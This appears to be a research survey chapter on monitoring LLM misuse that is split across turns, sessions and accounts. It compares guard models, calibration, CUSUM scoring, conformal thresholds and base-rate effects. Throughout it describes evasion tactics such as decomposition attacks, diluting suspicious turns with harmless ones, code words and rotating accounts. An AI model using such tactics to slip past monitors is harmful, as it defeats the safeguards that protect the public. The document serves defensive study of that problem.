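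The dialogues in all these tests were fixed in advance. Shen and colleagues also ran live tests in which an automated attacker could respond to blocks and try again. The attacker achieved 26% of the harmful aims after one round of five attempts, and just under 68% after five rounds. If every round had independently succeeded 26% of the time, the total would have been 1 − 0.74⁵, or about 78%. Retrying therefore helped the attacker nearly as much as it would against a monitor whose errors were random. The best of the other defences allowed about 77% after five rounds.

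### Do the responses themselves help?

TurnGate's results show that a monitor that reads responses can work well, but they don't establish that reading responses is the reason. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard also received the candidate response, and they missed most of the harmful dialogues.

In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Yueh-Han and colleagues (2025) proposed the Sequential Monitor, a useful comparison because it ignores the responses. As Shen and colleagues describe it, the monitor lists all the user's prompts so far and has a language model score, from 0 to 1, whether these tasks together serve a malicious goal. It blocks if the score exceeds 0.5.

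This method looks for malicious purpose rather than harmful capability. Prompts are the natural evidence of purpose because the user writes them but not the responses. A prompt-only monitor can also act before the model has generated anything. If it detects a harmful plan at the second turn, it has succeeded at identifying malicious purpose, even if the closure turn is the fourth.

Shen and colleagues compared the Sequential Monitor with an untrained monitor that received the full history and the candidate response. They ran both on the same three language models. Early blocks count as successes in the table.

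| Language model | Monitor | Harmful dialogues blocked | Harmless dialogues blocked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | with responses | 21.3% | 17.4% | 0.288 |
| GPT-5.2 | Sequential Monitor | 58.8% | 35.2% | 0.516 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | with responses | 28.1% | 19.1% | 0.345 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Sequential Monitor | 53.2% | 29.8% | 0.506 |
| Qwen3-4B | with responses | 29.2% | 24.7% | 0.330 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sequential Monitor | 16.9% | 10.2% | 0.216 |

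Access to the model's responses is not enough by itself for a monitor to separate harmful dialogues from harmless ones. With GPT-5.2, the monitor that read the responses blocked harmful dialogues only slightly more often than harmless ones. The Sequential Monitor separated them better, although it interrupted more than a third of the harmless dialogues. With Qwen3-4B, the order of the F1 scores reversed, but neither monitor separated the two classes well.

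Shen and colleagues asked the two monitors different questions, so the results do not show that responses are useless or distracting. The first monitor had to judge whether the latest exchange produced harmful content, and the second whether the tasks together were malicious. The second question suits MTID better, because the harm there usually lies in the combination of tasks. A fair test would ask both monitors the same question and vary only whether they saw the responses.

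A third untrained monitor, Intention Analysis, had an F1 of 0.416 with GPT-5.2, between the scores of the other two. It first describes the intention behind the conversation and then judges whether that intention is harmful. It does not receive the candidate response. Shen and colleagues say that it receives no earlier responses either, but the instructions they print tell the model to consider "all previous questions and responses", so it is unclear whether the monitor received them. It is also given a different question from the other two monitors.

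Training made a much larger difference. TurnGate and the untrained Qwen3-4B monitor use the same language model, kind of input and question, but training raised F1 from 0.330 to 0.699. This comparison isolates the effect of training on MTID, but it can't measure the effect of the responses because both versions received them.

The study lacks a version of TurnGate trained on the same dialogues without responses. All the trained versions received the full history and the candidate response. Graph-COM's public *TurnGate* code has scripts for training three versions, and all three include the responses. *Conf-Guard* tests monitors with and without responses, but it also changes the meaning of the label between the two settings, so that comparison would not isolate the effect of the responses either.

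It is hard to predict how well a monitor would perform without the model's responses. The closure turn depends on what the responses contain, so choosing the right moment should be harder without them. But the automated attacker chose each question based on the previous answers, so the prompts contain indirect evidence about the responses. For example, a follow-up question about a particular detail suggests that the model has already supplied it.

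Some prompts also reveal the user's aim. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the third prompt openly asks for help with a phishing website, and TurnGate correctly blocks the response. A monitor that saw only that prompt could have blocked it too, although they present the example as a case for reading responses. The two login users better illustrate why responses matter, since their prompts are identical and only the responses differ. A test set of such pairs would directly measure how much reading the responses improves detection.

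### Anthropic's combined classifier

Separate evidence supports reading prompts and responses together. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for prompts and another for responses, and Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past both by disguising the content. In an example from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, an answer about "food flavorings" looks harmless unless the classifier also reads the prompt, which uses the phrase as code for chemicals. Attackers also scattered a request across a long prompt, and the request often became recognisable only when the model put it back together in its answer.

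The replacement, called an exchange classifier, checks the prompt and then evaluates the response in the context of the conversation as the model writes it. Cunningham and colleagues asked people to find ways past each system and get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions and the answers had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's.

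| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries by testers | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Refusals in production traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 |

The exchange classifier had less than half as many vulnerabilities per query as the older system and also refused fewer requests. But testers found only two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. They would have found about four at the older system's rate, so the difference in vulnerabilities could easily be chance.

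The exchange classifier also used a larger model to evaluate responses than the older system did, which accounts for the extra computation and perhaps for some of the improvement. The two systems also protected different versions of Claude, though Cunningham and colleagues do not expect this to matter much. The explanation based on code words is convincing, but the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from reading both sides together.

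The results also concern a different problem from TurnGate's. Anthropic's testers tried to obtain content that is dangerous in itself, often in disguise, and the exchange classifier needs the prompt to interpret such a response. In the login session, every response is clear, and the difficulty is judging what the responses enable together.

Later versions removed most of the extra compute. In the final system, a classifier that needs very little compute checks all traffic using the protected model's internal activations, and only about 5.5% of exchanges go to a larger classifier. The whole system's relative compute is 3.5 on the scale in the table. A company that monitors another provider's model usually has no access to those activations and would have to pay for a separate classifier.

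### Before or after delivery

TurnGate needs the complete response before it can decide, so the user has to wait until the model finishes writing. An exchange classifier can let the text appear as the model generates it and stop it partway, but by then the user may have seen part of a harmful answer.

*THRD* (2026), a defence that combines several untrained evaluators, checks each response only after the user has received it and uses the verdict at the next turn. The rationale is that one partly helpful response is rarely a complete violation, but it does indicate where the conversation is going. This suits a gradual attack that is still unfinished. At the closure turn, the verdict on the response comes too late, because the user already has the last piece. *THRD* may still block that response based on the new prompt and the history, which it also evaluates.

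*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) criticises TurnGate and similar defences for reducing the whole conversation to a single score. It uses four separate checks instead. Three examine the conversation before the model answers, and the fourth examines the finished response. An analyst cannot tell from TurnGate's one-digit output whether the user's questions or the model's answer led to the block. With separate checks, the analyst can at least see which one failed.

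A monitor can also use the responses without assessing what they enable. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, track how often the model refuses. Some users repeat a forbidden request in new forms until the model gives in, so a falling refusal rate can be a warning sign. The monitor measures the slope of the refusal rate over the latest turns, reverses its sign to get S, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

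score = σ(κS)

The constant κ controls how strongly the score reacts. If the refusal rate falls by 0.2 per turn and κ is 5, the score is σ(1), or about 0.73. A harmless user can produce the same pattern by explaining a request that the model misunderstood. The model never refuses in either login session, so S is 0 and the score stays at 0.5. This signal therefore cannot distinguish the user who got textbook answers from the one who got the names of the exempt accounts.

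## What does a confidence score mean, and when should it raise an alarm?

Most monitors output a score between 0 and 1, and a security team has to decide which scores should raise an alarm. The team is rarely justified in reading 0.8 as an 80% chance that the user is malicious, because what the score means depends on how the monitor was trained, what its labels mean and how common malicious users are.

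### Why 0.8 need not mean 80%

A guard model such as Llama Guard calculates a raw number for every word it could output next. To get a score, a monitor takes the numbers for "safe" and "unsafe", here z₁ and z₂, and converts their difference to a value between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(z₁ − z₂))

If z₂ exceeds z₁ by 1.39, the score is 0.8. The formula makes the scores of the two words add up to 1, but it does not ensure that 80% of the texts scored 0.8 are harmful. Training rewards high scores for the right word, so a model can keep raising its scores on the training examples long after it classifies them correctly. It is then often too confident on new texts.

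A monitor is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that about 80% of all cases scored 0.8 turn out to be positive. The usual way to measure this is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a guard model's verdicts into groups by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were right, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

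Here nₘ is the number of verdicts in group m and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 verdicts at 0.95 confidence and 40 at 0.65. If 48 of the first group (80%) and 26 of the second (65%) are right, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9%.

A low ECE does not make a monitor useful. If half the texts in a test set are harmful, a monitor that gave every text a score of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell harmful texts from harmless ones. Researchers therefore often also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the correct answer (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). The constant monitor would have a Brier score of 0.25, while a monitor that was always certain and right would have a Brier score of 0.

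Tests of guard models usually label a text positive if annotators considered it harmful. Even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.8 then means an 80% chance that the text would be labeled harmful, not an 80% chance that the user has a malicious purpose.

### How well calibrated are guard models?

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, at 11.4%. They regard any ECE above 10% as poor. On one set of prompts they examined closely, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with confidence above 90%.

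The error also varied greatly between datasets. Llama Guard had an ECE of 68.1% on prompts from HarmBench but 9.0% on a dataset from OpenAI. WildGuard's ECE was 6.3% on the HarmBench prompts and 33.8% on the OpenAI dataset. A single calibration figure for a guard model is therefore a poor guide to how well calibrated its scores are on a provider's own traffic.

On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. That F1 means at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. If both figures are right, most of the calibration error therefore came from correct verdicts with too little confidence. A security team that lowered all of WildGuard's confidence scores would make that problem worse.

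Temperature scaling, one of two simple corrections that need no retraining, divides the difference between z₁ and z₂ by a constant T, chosen on labelled examples. With T = 2, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.875. The scaling doesn't change the order of the scores or any verdict at a threshold of 0.5.

Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. It gives the guard model an empty input, such as a single space, and treats its scores as the model's bias. It then divides each score for a real text by the matching score for the empty input and rescales the results to add up to 1. The correction can be drastic when the bias is strong. WildGuard gave a single space a score of 0.995 for "safe", so a text it scored 0.10 for "unsafe" would end up at about 0.96.

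The table shows the average ECE before and after each correction for four of the cases that Liu and colleagues tested.

| Guard model and task | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 2, prompts | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Llama Guard, responses | 22.7% | 19.4% | 19.1% |
| MD-Judge, responses | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |

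Neither method works reliably. Temperature scaling was at a disadvantage in this test, because Liu and colleagues chose T on one dataset and used it on all the others. A provider may well be in the same position, since it rarely has labelled examples of the attacks it will face next.

Newer guard models do better, at least in their developers' tests. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an ECE of 4.3% for a model that outputs only a score, and 1.5% after temperature scaling. The paper compares this model with one that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Of the reasoning model's scores, 99.8% were almost exactly 0 or 1, which leaves hardly any room to adjust a threshold. When the researchers limited false positives to 1%, the reasoning model kept only about a tenth of its recall.

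A guard model can rank texts by harmfulness more accurately than another model and still give less accurate probabilities. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built a guard model that compares how probable a text would be if it were harmful with how probable it would be if it were harmless. Its probabilities were more accurate than Qwen3Guard's, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 8.8% against 13.8%, but Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones.

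In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on probabilities instead of labels. They stopped a model after the first few tokens of its answer, let it finish the answer 16 times, and used the share of unsafe endings as the target score. ProbGuard's average expected calibration error (ECE) was 71.9% lower than the best alternative's. However, the alternatives had no training in this kind of forecast, and another model judged the endings, so ProbGuard is calibrated to that model's judgments. Its score also estimates the probability that one answer will turn out unsafe, which is a narrower question than whether a conversation is malicious.

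### The same score at a different base rate

A monitor calibrated on a test set stays calibrated only on traffic with a similar base rate, which is the share of conversations that are malicious. Suppose half the test set is malicious and a perfectly calibrated monitor scores a conversation 0.8. The odds of malice are then 4 to 1. They would be 1 to 1 without the evidence in the conversation, so the evidence multiplies the odds by 4. This factor, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more often such evidence occurs in malicious conversations than in harmless ones.

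In real traffic, the starting odds may be 1 to 9,999. The same evidence raises them to 4 to 9,999, a probability of 0.04%. The score of 0.8 is still correct for the test set but 2,000 times too high for the traffic.

Lek and colleagues' guard model illustrates the adjustment because its output, s, estimates the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They flag a text if s is above 0, which assumes that harmful and harmless texts are equally common. If 1 in 10,000 texts were harmful, s would have to exceed ln 9,999, or about 9.2, for a text to be more likely harmful than not.

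### Combining the scores of several turns

A monitor that scores each turn separately has to combine those scores into one judgement about the session. Suppose each of the five login questions scores 0.2. The maximum and the average are then both 0.2. But if each score is the probability that its turn is malicious, and the turns are independent, the probability that at least one is malicious is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67.

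The last method makes long conversations look dangerous. Fifty harmless turns with a score of 0.02 each would give 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 0.64, nearly as much as the login session. The scores are also unlikely to be independent, since one person with one purpose wrote all five questions.

Bayes' rule offers a sounder method. It starts from the base rate and multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 users is malicious and that each login question is three times as common among malicious users as among harmless ones. If the five pieces of evidence are independent, the odds become

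(1/9,999) × 3⁵ = 243/9,999,

a probability of about 2.4%. If all five repeat the same evidence, only one factor of 3 counts, and the probability is about 0.03%.

The two answers differ by a factor of 80, and it is impossible to tell from the scores alone which is closer to the right value. Someone preparing a security review who has asked about account lockouts will probably ask about password resets next, so the second question adds little evidence of malice, even if it would have been suspicious by itself. To find the right value, a provider would need to know how often whole sequences of questions occur among malicious and harmless users, but it has few confirmed malicious users to count.

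Some systems use a hand-made formula instead. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, designed one for filters that sit between an application and the model and search the user's messages for suspicious phrases, such as an instruction to enter "developer mode". Corll points out that an average, however weighted, can never exceed the highest score of any single turn. If every turn scores 0.5 and the threshold is 0.7, the filter never blocks the conversation, no matter how long the user persists. Corll's formula adds to the highest score instead:

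score = highest turn score + 0.45 × share of turns with a match + 0.15 × (number of categories − 1)

Rising scores and messages that nearly repeat each other add further bonuses. The total cannot exceed 1, and the filter blocks at 0.7. Four turns that each score 0.5 in the same category give 0.95. A single match of 0.3 in four turns gives 0.41. The login session, with 0.2 on every turn and one category, would get 0.65 and pass.

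On 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, nearly all of them real, the formula had a recall of 90.8% and a false-positive rate of 1.2%. The recall is probably too optimistic, because Corll assembled nearly all the attacks from suspicious sentences in the same categories that the filter looks for. Recall was zero on the harmless-looking questions in SafeMTData because their scores were all zero, which left nothing for any formula to combine.

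The formula's output is also not a probability. When Corll raised the factor for persistence from 0.375 to 0.4, recall jumped from 77.4% to 89.8%. Two categories have a score of 0.3, and adding 0.4 gives exactly the threshold of 0.7, so a whole group of attacks reached it at once. Corll wants persistence to count, but the formula uses the share of matching turns, not their number. Four matches in four turns therefore score the same as twenty in twenty, and an attacker can lower the score by adding harmless turns.

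Mishra and colleagues combined three signals in a weighted sum: the falling refusal rate, drift away from the user's first topic, and the build-up of sensitive information. On their own synthetic conversations, the sum had an AUC of only about 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Two guard models and GPT-4o mini reached nearly 1.0 on the same kind of conversation, so the text contained the evidence, but the three signals or their weights missed it.

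### The cumulative-sum rule

Factories have long used a simple rule to notice when a machine starts to drift out of adjustment. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations over time:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), with an alarm if Sₜ ≥ h

In a conversation, xₜ is the score of turn t, and k is a baseline somewhat above the usual score of a harmless turn. The sum starts at S₀ = 0, rises when a turn scores above k, and falls when a turn scores below it. Because the sum can't fall below zero, a user can't use a long harmless opening to offset high scores later.

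Suppose a monitor gives the login questions the following invented scores, with k = 0.25 and h = 0.70.

| Turn | Subject | xₜ | xₜ − k | Sₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | single sign-on | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | account lockout | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | password resets | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 4 | exempt accounts | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 5 | login records | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 (alarm) |

No single turn reaches 0.70, but the sum does at turn 5. If all five questions had scored 0.2, as in the earlier example, the sum would have stayed at zero. Lowering k or h would raise the alarm earlier but cause more false alarms.

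An attacker can slow the sum's growth by asking unrelated questions. If the user asked two of them after turn 4, each with a score of 0, the sum would drop from 0.50 to 0.25 and then to 0. The question about login records would then raise it only to 0.25.

Yan and colleagues use CUSUM in SafeDream. Before adding the scores, they convert each one to log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)), and set k to the average log-odds in harmless conversations. A score of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. This gives very confident scores a lot of weight, which is reasonable if the scores are calibrated. If the guard model is overconfident, one wrong score could set off the alarm by itself.

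When Yan and colleagues removed CUSUM from SafeDream, false positives rose from 7.9% to 13.8%, but recall also rose, from 88.7% to 93.8%. F1 hardly changed (0.891 with CUSUM and 0.879 without). They conclude that CUSUM is essential for suppressing false alarms. A higher threshold would also have reduced both false alarms and recall, so comparing recall at equal false-positive rates would be better evidence.

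CUSUM is mathematically proven to detect a change as quickly as any rule can for a given rate of false alarms, but the proof assumes that scores average below k while a conversation is harmless and above k once misuse begins. An August 2026 audit, *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy), found that this assumption failed for many successful attacks. Consistent with this, GradSafe gave most Crescendo attacks lower scores than ordinary conversations.

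### Choosing a threshold

If a score p is a calibrated probability of malice, the best threshold follows from the costs of the two possible errors. A false alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) · c₁, where c₁ is the cost of bothering a harmless user. Silence has an expected cost of p · c₂, where c₂ is the cost of a missed attack. An alarm is worthwhile if

p > c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

If missing an attack is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the threshold for an alarm is a 1% probability of attack. TurnGate's training uses similar penalties and adds others for timing. The threshold should also depend on what the alarm does. A low threshold makes sense if the alarm only sends a conversation to a second check, since a false alarm then does little harm. Blocking a user or closing an account by mistake does much more harm, so those actions need stronger evidence.

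This method needs calibrated probabilities, which few monitors provide. Conformal prediction can set a threshold using any score, calibrated or not.

### Conf-Guard: a threshold with a guarantee

*Conf-Guard* applies conformal prediction to conversations. A developer first chooses a target γ, the share of attacks to stop in time, and collects n malicious conversations that the monitor has not trained on. Each is labeled with the turn where the model first gives a response it should have withheld. The developer then runs the monitor on these conversations and picks the highest threshold that would have stopped at least (n + 1)γ of them before the user saw that response.

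With 60 conversations and a target of 90%, the formula gives 61 × 0.9 = 54.9, so the threshold has to stop 55 of the 60. With 15 conversations, it has to stop all 15. With eight, it would have to stop at least 8.1, which is impossible, so Conf-Guard halts every conversation at the start.

The monitor is guaranteed to stop a new malicious conversation in time with a probability of at least γ. This guarantee holds for any scoring method, but a poor method will need a threshold so low that the monitor also stops many harmless users. *Conf-Guard* acknowledges that a monitor could satisfy the guarantee by stopping every conversation.

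The guarantee does not limit false refusals or give the probability that a particular flagged user is malicious, and the 90% rate may not hold for each type of attack. The 90% is an average over possible sets of calibration conversations. With 60 independent conversations and no tied scores, the true rate for one particular set would typically be between about 86% and 94%, but it could be lower.

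The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that swapping the new conversation with any calibration conversation would not change the probabilities. The turns within a conversation may depend on each other in any way. Hiring randomly chosen teams to attack the model would satisfy the assumption if future attackers came from the same pool. But the assumption may not hold for real attackers, who invent new methods and can change their approach once they learn what the monitor blocks.

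When the developers calibrated Conf-Guard on some attack strategies and tested it on others, the guarantee held in most cases but not all. When the calibration and test conversations came from the same source, they found no violations across 78 combinations of dataset, setting and classifier. The guarantee also held in one test with as few as 15 calibration conversations.

In a separate comparison, the developers set each monitor's threshold to stop 5% of harmless conversations, then measured how many attacks still succeeded. Conf-Guard combined an existing classifier's score with a measure of how unusual a response is compared with harmless ones. Some of the models under attack had instructions to comply more readily.

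| Attacks | Model under attack | Best single classifier | Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by Gemini | standard | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| Generated by Gemini | more compliant | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Generated by GPT | standard | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Generated by GPT | more compliant | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| Written by people | standard | 31.4% | 19.8% |
| Written by people | more compliant | 56.2% | 47.2% |

Conf-Guard's advantage is clearest on attacks written by people, where it reduced successes by 9 to 12 percentage points. But those attacks also succeeded far more often than the generated ones. The harmless conversations in those two rows came from real users, which also makes the task harder. With the standard model, Conf-Guard let through about one attack in five at a false-refusal rate of 5%. Guaranteeing that 90% of attacks are caught on the same data would therefore mean stopping more than 5%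 of harmless users, which no popular chat service could accept.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a provider handles a million conversations, of which 100 are malicious. Its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which is better than most detectors in the tests so far. The monitor raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of the 999,900 harmless conversations), so fewer than 1% of its alarms are true.

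In general, with recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate π,

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

For half of the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one harmless conversation in 11,000. A rate of 0.05%, about the share of production traffic that Anthropic's final system flagged, would produce about 500 false alarms and a precision of 15%. Raising recall to 100% would add only ten true alarms, so at such a low base rate nearly all the improvement has to come from reducing false positives.

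Reported precision often comes from tests with a base rate much higher than 1 in 10,000. In Corll's test, where 5.5% of the conversations were attacks, 81.5% of the alarms were true. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision at 1 in 10,000 would be 0.75%. *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for AI agents, calls its base rate of 8.1% realistic. At that rate, a monitor with a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6% has a precision of 60%. At 1 in 10,000, its precision would be 0.17%.

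Nobody outside the providers knows the true base rate, and it depends on what counts as malicious. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of real-world use, based on earlier collections of user conversations. That figure covers malicious queries in general, so a provider looking for something specific, such as planned break-ins, should expect far fewer.

Monitors with the same F1 can also create very different workloads. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested how well language models detect employees who attack their own company. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both had an F1 of 0.80, but DeepSeek referred 3 people for investigation and Llama referred 41.

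### Second-stage review

A provider can run a second check on every flagged conversation before acting. If that check has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, it keeps 81 of the 90 true alarms and about 200 of the 9,999 false ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
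| Flagged by the monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Kept by an independent second check | 81 | 200 | 29% |
| Kept by a second check that repeats half the false alarms | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

The second check reads only 1% of the traffic, so it can be slow and expensive. If a person needed five minutes per conversation, reviewing all 10,089 alarms would take about 840 hours. Reviewing the 281 that remain after an automated second check would take about 23 hours. The second check lowers recall from 90% to 81%, because it can discard true alarms but can't recover attacks that the monitor missed.

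*Agentic Security* (2026) describes the same arithmetic for automated searches for software flaws. An alarm's likelihood ratio is recall divided by the false-positive rate, and the ratios of independent stages multiply. In the table, the first stage has a ratio of 90 and the second 45, so together they multiply the odds by 4,050. In the paper's example, a second stage raises precision from 0.14 to 0.57 at a base rate of 5%.

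The last row of the table shows what happens without independence. Many of the 9,999 false alarms will be conversations that resemble attacks, such as administrators asking about login systems. A second language model that reads the same transcripts will probably flag many of them too. *Agentic Security* warns that two stages from the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs, and recommends that the second stage use a different provider, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule that checks something the first model cannot fake.

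Another option is to refer the cases the monitor is least certain about, including some it would have passed. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, referring the least confident half reduced the error rate on the remaining cases from 17.2% to 5.5%. Half of a million conversations would be far too many for people to read, so a provider could refer only those with scores in a narrow band near the threshold. Conversations like the login session might fall outside that band, because a guard model can be very confident that each of five ordinary questions is safe.

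A person who sees only the transcript will have as much trouble as a second model telling an administrator from an intruder. A system prompt, the account's earlier conversations or a reply from the user could help, because they add evidence that isn't in the transcript.

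## How is misuse found when it is split over sessions or accounts?

Suppose the person asking about the login system opens a new conversation for each of the five questions. A monitor with a scope of one session then reads only one ordinary question at a time, like a guard model that judges single messages. DeepContext's running state and SpecGuard's automata don't help, because both reset with every conversation. If the person also uses a different account for each question, even a monitor that reads an account's whole history sees only one question per account.

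*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of an aim hidden in separate questions. In January 2025, an attacker set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel. According to press reports quoted in the paper, the attacker had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but not how to build a bomb. Many people ask about each of the three topics for harmless reasons.

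### What connects one session to another

To connect two sessions, the provider has to keep the earlier conversation, or at least a score or summary of it, until the later one takes place. It also needs a reason to think that the two sessions belong together.

| Signal | What it can connect | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Account or access key | sessions of one customer | colleagues share accounts, and thieves use stolen keys |
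| Payment method or network address | several accounts of one buyer | a company or reseller may pay for many unrelated users |
| Similar tasks or wording | accounts that have nothing else in common | many people do the same job |
| Timing | accounts that work in step or take over from each other | most people in a time zone work the same hours |

A shared payment card is an observed link between two accounts, but the conclusion that one person or group is behind both is inferred.

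Similar tasks alone are weak evidence of a link because there are so many sessions to compare. A million sessions form about 500 billion pairs, so a similarity test that wrongly linked one unrelated pair in a million would produce about 500,000 false links. Providers get better results by looking for similar tasks among accounts that already share something else, such as a payment card or a network address.

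All of these signals depend on how long the provider keeps conversations. If it keeps them for 30 days, a user needs over 120 days to ask the five login questions without any two being in storage together. That delay is an obstacle for an attacker in a hurry, but much less of one for a patient attacker or one with several accounts.

### A benchmark for monitors that remember a user

Brown and colleagues built a benchmark for defences that follow a user over many separate queries. Their attacker has two models. A strong one, such as GPT-5, refuses dangerous requests. A weak one runs on the attacker's own computer and answers anything, but doesn't know enough. The weak model splits a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts, the strong model answers the parts, and the weak model puts the answers together. The benefit to the attacker is the uplift,

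Δ = r₁ − r₀,

where r₁ is the share of dangerous questions the attacker gets right this way and r₀ is the share the weak model gets right alone.

Most existing test questions cannot measure this, because weak models can answer them or strong models don't refuse them. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge from the WMDP dataset to make them more harmful. They kept a question only if three strong models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused it and weak models usually got it wrong. Of 4,800 candidates, they kept 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity.

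Splitting the questions worked best against GPT-5, the model that refused most. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly and 18.7% under the best of four jailbreak methods. With the improved splitting attack, the attacker got 50.6% right. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions anyway, ordinary jailbreaks did better than splitting. The questions are multiple choice, so an attacker can get some right by guessing, and the weak model alone did about as well as guessing.

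To test detection, Brown and colleagues used split-up parts of the refused questions as harmful prompts and split-up parts of the original WMDP questions as harmless ones. They first scored each prompt alone, then tested a defence that assesses the user.

A guard model scores each prompt, and the defence keeps a buffer of each user's 30 highest-scoring prompts, however old they are. A second model reads the buffer with every new query and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the provider refuses all further requests. The table gives AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

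| Model that judges | Jailbreak prompts, one at a time | Split-up prompts, one at a time | Users, with the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.71 | 0.60 | – |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on these attacks | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | – | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The buffer helped the larger general model much more than the guard model, probably because finding a pattern in 30 prompts takes more reasoning than labelling one. Some improvement was likely anyway, since a user's history contains more evidence than a single prompt.

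Brown and colleagues chose the buffer over a simple window of recent queries because an attacker can flush the window with harmless questions. The buffer is harder to flush, but it depends on the scores of single prompts. Suppose a user has sent 390 harmless prompts and 10 harmful ones. An AUC of 0.76 means that a harmless prompt outscores a harmful one 24% of the time, so on average about 94 harmless prompts would rank above a given harmful one. The buffer holds only 30 prompts, so some harmful prompts would score high enough to get in, but many would not. Brown and colleagues also found that diluting the harmful queries still raised the false-positive rate considerably for every classifier they tried.

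The simulated users also differ from real attackers in how their prompts are chosen. To create a harmful user's history, the researchers drew prompts at random, each with a certain chance of being harmful, and they don't describe a step that makes the harmful ones part of one plan. The test may therefore measure whether a monitor notices many suspicious prompts in one history, which is easier than recognising that five harmless-looking ones form a plan. The researchers also assume that the provider can trace all queries to one user, so the results don't cover an attacker who changes accounts.

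### Summaries and clusters

A provider with millions of users cannot have a model reread every account's full history whenever a new prompt arrives. If an account has 200 sessions of 3,000 words each, its history is 600,000 words long. Summarizing each session in 60 words would reduce that to 12,000 words, which a language model can easily read at once.

Clio, from 2024, is one of two methods of this kind that Anthropic described early on. It uses a language model to extract the topic of each conversation, groups conversations with similar embeddings, and has a model write a short description of each group. It then arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that wrote spam for search engines with similarly built prompts, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Brown and colleagues mention Clio as a precedent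 that analyses groups of users, whereas their defence analyses each user separately.

The other method, hierarchical summarisation, tracks activity by account. Anthropic developed it for a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, where a single task can take hundreds of small steps. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so a reviewer can see what an account has been doing and open the original text when necessary.

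A summary usually keeps the subject of a conversation, the kind of help the user wanted and whether the model refused. It tends to lose the exact wording, the order of the questions and how specific the answers were. For the session with the fourth login question, a model might write, "The user asked about exceptions to two-step login and received general advice." Five such summaries could be condensed to, "The user regularly asks about login security." That is accurate, but it leaves out that all five questions concerned one company and that together they covered the ways in, the exceptions and the traces.

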